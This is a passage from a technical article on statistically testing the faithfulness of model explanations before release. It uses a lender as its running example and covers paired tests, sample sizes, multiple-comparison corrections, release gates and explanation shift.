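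| When choosing or replacing the explainer | Several more replacement rules; explanations degraded in steps; retraining tests | Can take days |

The quick test can only find serious faults. With 50 examples, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of ±11 points, so the test won't reveal a gradual decline. It should reveal a bug that attaches the scores to the wrong feature names, because the explanations would then perform no better than the random controls.

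### Is a fall in the score real?

Suppose 80% of explanations passed for the last release and 76% pass for the new one. If the lender tested each version on its own random sample of 500 applicants, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of 9, so the whole change may be chance.

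Much of this uncertainty arises because some applicants are harder to explain than others, and one sample may contain more of them. Testing both versions on the same 500 applicants removes this source of error. The results might look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 365 | 35 |
| **Old version fails** | 15 | 85 |

The pass rates are again 80% and 76%, but only 50 applicants have a different result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for paired data:

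standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of examples)

Each applicant's difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error is 1.4 points, so the interval is now a fall of roughly 1 to 7 points. McNemar's test, which measures how easily chance could produce a split of 35 to 15, gives a *p*-value of about 0.005. The gain in precision depends on how often the two versions agree. If their results were unrelated, about 96 applicants would change from pass to fail and 76 from fail to pass, and the standard error would be 2.6 points again.

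Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of examples needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level:

examples = 7.85 × variance of the differences / (size of the difference)²

For a four-point fall, this gives about 480 applicants if the two versions agree as much as in the table. With separate samples, the lender would need about 1,680 for each version. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons of language models on public accuracy tests, pairing reduced the number of examples needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also notes that several popular calculators are made for separate samples, and that a user who adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way can get half the correct number, as in one example that gave 515 instead of 1,028.

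### Repeated runs and related cases

Random variation between runs of a language model or of LIME adds to the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the variation between examples:

total variance = variance between examples + variance between runs of the same example

Averaging several runs reduces only the variance between runs, not the variance between questions. Wang found that the variance between runs was usually the larger of the two when comparing language models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing the models' results by question or averaging runs lowered this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

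If the team has more examples, adding them is better than repeating runs on the same ones. Suppose the difference between two versions has a variance of 0.02 between examples and 0.08 between runs. One run on each of 500 examples gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Five runs on each reduce it to 0.8, but one run on each of 2,500 examples reduces it to 0.6 with the same number of calls. Repeated runs make sense when examples are scarce, as with rare medical cases or questions where a hint changes the answer.

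If the lender tests ten slightly altered versions of each of 500 applications, it has 500 independent cases, not 5,000. It should therefore resample whole applications to calculate the confidence interval, as with several hints on one question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. Software should do the resampling automatically, because people can't tell from a table of 5,000 results that the interval is too narrow.

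A lender can check its whole procedure by comparing its current release with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models' behaviour changes between versions, includes such a test on two samples from the same model. The lender can repeatedly compare two runs of its release that use different random seeds. If the pipeline reports a significant fall in much more than 5% of these comparisons, the intervals are too narrow.

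### Testing many things at once

Six tests on each of five subgroups make 30 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here 30, so each one needs a *p*-value below 0.0017. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. If the three smallest *p*-values are 0.0008, 0.0030 and 0.0045, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm flag only the smallest, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. Holm suits release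 gates, where a false alarm would needlessly block a release, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits drawing up a list of cases for someone to investigate.

These corrections can also hide real problems. The fall from 80% to 76% had a *p*-value of about 0.005, which would not be significant among 30 comparisons. If the lender had chosen three comparisons in advance as grounds for blocking a release, the threshold would be about 0.017, and the fall would be significant.

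### When should a result block a release?

A significant fall isn't necessarily a serious one. With 50,000 examples, a fall of half a point could be significant without mattering to anyone. With 50 examples, a fall of ten points might not be significant. The lender should therefore decide in advance how large a fall it would accept, say five points, and compare the whole interval with that limit:

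- If the whole interval is below five points, the version passes.
- If the whole interval is above five points, the lender blocks the release.
- If the interval includes five points, the lender tests more cases or has someone review the failures.

The paired result, a fall of roughly 1 to 7 points, would go to review. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses limits fixed in advance. Without them, a team could treat "no significant change" as proof of no change, and a small sample would make the test easier to pass. The lender also needs a fixed minimum, because if each release were compared only with the last one, a fall of three points would pass every time and add up to 15 points after five releases.

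Some results are clear enough to justify a block, while others have too many innocent explanations:

| Action | Results that justify it |
|---|---|
| Block | The explainer gives wrong scores for the linear model; the explanation stays identical after the team randomizes the weights; the explanation says that a feature had no effect, but changing that feature reliably reverses decisions; the fall is clearly larger than the limit |
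| Review | The interval includes the limit; the two replacement rules disagree; the scores and the model's sensitivity to each feature don't match; only one subgroup gets worse |
| Record | A new test has no history yet; the explanations agree less with human reasons; the raw mean drop differs between two models |

The pipeline should flag mismatches between scores and sensitivity for review, because Spieker and colleagues treat them as a reason for further analysis rather than as proof that the explainer is faulty.

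Blocking a release can also do harm, for instance if the new version fixes a security problem. Sometimes a team can release the model and withhold the explanation. A film recommender works without explanations, but a US lender must give accurate reasons when it refuses credit, so it would have to keep the old version or find another explainer.

### What published pipelines do

Current practice is far from this. None of three recent guides to testing machine-learning models before release sets a threshold for the faithfulness of explanations.

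In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for models that predict heart disease. It blocks a release if the share of positive predictions, or either of two error rates, differs by more than 0.05 between men and women. They write that SHAP and LIME explanations also become "operational gates", but the paper sets limits only for fairness and changes in the data. The pipeline produces explanations and stores them with the model but never tests them. The evidence for the explanations is that the top features fit clinical knowledge and that ten clinicians gave the main SHAP chart 4.5 out of 5, which supports their plausibility.

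The fairness gate uses a fixed limit of five percentage points, but its sample is too small to show whether the true difference is below that. The main dataset has 303 patients, and only a fifth of them, about 61, are in the set used for the check. Even if half of these were women, the difference between men's and women's rates would have a standard error of about 13 points if both rates were near 50%. Hossain and colleagues also report a difference of seven points in production and describe it as compliant, although it exceeds their limit. Computing time may be one reason why pipelines don't test explanations. Producing the SHAP explanations took 125 seconds, compared with 41 for the fairness check.

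Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, describes a more general framework that keeps a register of tests, runs them automatically, stores every result and compares each new model with the one in use. Only models that pass all the tests go live. The tests cover data quality, changes in the data, model quality and the pipeline itself, but not explanations. A team could add explanation tests to the register, though Ahmed acknowledges that the framework doesn't account for the cost of testing.

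Results that need review could also go unnoticed in the framework. In Ahmed's example, a model's accuracy fell below the limit when noise was added to its input, and the test returned a warning. But the published algorithm classes a whole set of tests only as passed, failed or in error, and sends an alert only for the last two, so a warning would trigger no alert unless it counted as a failure. A team that wants a review category has to make sure that each warning reaches someone who can hold the release.

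SE-ML's *Produce Explainability Artifacts as First-Class Training Outputs*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, advises teams to treat a training run without explanations as incomplete. It recommends producing charts of the most important features, overall and by subgroup, along with examples of correct and incorrect predictions. It also recommends storing these with the model and comparing them across versions if quality drops. Having these records makes later tests much easier, but the guidance doesn't include checking whether the explanations are faithful. If they aren't, comparing them could lead the team to look for the fault in the wrong feature.

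### A changed model or a broken explainer?

Suppose the lender updates its model and its SHAP software together, and the average win rate falls from 80% to 61%. It can find the cause by testing all four combinations:

| | Old explainer | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 80% | 60% |
| **New model** | 79% | 61% |

The new explainer scores poorly on both models, so the fault is probably in the software or its settings, such as a new background sample. If both explainers scored well on the old model and poorly on the new one, the cause would be the new model. It might combine features in a way that SHAP describes poorly, or rely on redundant features, which lowers the score of even a perfect explanation.

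Explanations can also change while the win rate stays the same. Quantus' guidelines give the example of a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. After retraining, it may use the other, and a faithful explanation will then name that feature instead. The lender might see "mortgage payments 30 days late" replaced by "mortgage payments 60 days late" in thousands of letters and suspect a bug. To check, it can test each set of explanations on both models. If the old explanations do better on the old model and the new ones do better on the new model, the explainer is correctly following a change in the model.

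This comparison isn't possible when a language model explains itself, because the model and the explainer are the same network. The team can still separate the effects of the model, the explanation prompt, and the judge by changing one at a time.

### When a team keeps using the same test

Developers learn which examples are in a test and adjust their work to them, even if they never train on the score. Suppose a team tries 20 settings for its explainer, all with a true pass rate of 80%, and keeps the one that scores best on 500 examples. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. Testing every setting on the same examples makes the errors more alike, which shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. Over many releases, these gains can raise the score even though the explanations haven't improved.

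Repeating a test until it passes has a similar effect. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing by luck, five attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once. The team should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result.

As a simple safeguard, the team can keep one fixed set of examples for comparing releases and draw a fresh set for each release. If the pass rate rises from 80% to 90% on the fixed set but only from 80% to 81% on the fresh ones, most of the improvement is specific to the fixed set. But fresh examples don't help if the developers have adapted to the type of test. An explainer adjusted to do well when black pixels replace the removed input may do equally well on new photographs altered the same way, so the team also needs a replacement rule, or a type of hint, that the developers haven't used.

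### From stored data to live data

An explanation method that worked on last year's applications may fail on this year's. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a way to notice when a model starts to use new data differently. It needs no correct answers, which often arrive late or never. The method has four steps:

1. Compute SHAP scores for stored validation data and for new data.
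2. Label each set of scores "old" or "new".
3. Train a simple classifier on half of them to tell old from new.
4. Test the classifier on the other half.

If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using the features in much the same way as before. Mougan and colleagues measure the classifier's performance as the probability that it gives a random new case a higher "new" score than a random old one, so 0.5 is chance. With 250 test cases of each kind, a result between about 0.45 and 0.55 could be luck.

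Their simulations show why checking only the inputs or the outputs isn't enough. In one, a model adds two features together. The first ranged from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2 in the old data, and the new data reversed these ranges. The predictions had the same distribution, but the contributions changed, with the first feature now adding 1 on average and the second subtracting 1. A lender in this position would refuse the same share of applicants, but the reasons in its refusal letters would be quite different. In another, the only change was in a feature that the model didn't use. A check on the inputs raised an alarm, although the predictions and the SHAP scores stayed the same.

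Mougan and colleagues also tried the method on real data. They trained a model on Californian records from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to records from 2018. California differed least, and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of how the model used citizenship status.

The method can't detect a change in the relationship between the features and the correct answer. If a recession makes people with the same records more likely to default, the inputs and SHAP scores can stay the same, but the model's predictions will be wrong. The method also doesn't test faithfulness, because an explainer that is wrong in the same way about old and new data will show no shift.

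A detected shift is a good reason to repeat the perturbation tests on recent inputs. Deletion tests compare the model's outputs with one another, so they don't need correct answers either. The lender can draw 500 recent applications, run the release tests on them with the current model, and compare the pass rate with the pre-release rate. The two samples contain different applicants, so the results can't be paired, and a four-point fall could again be due to chance. The lender would need about 1,680 applications from each period to detect a fall of that size reliably.
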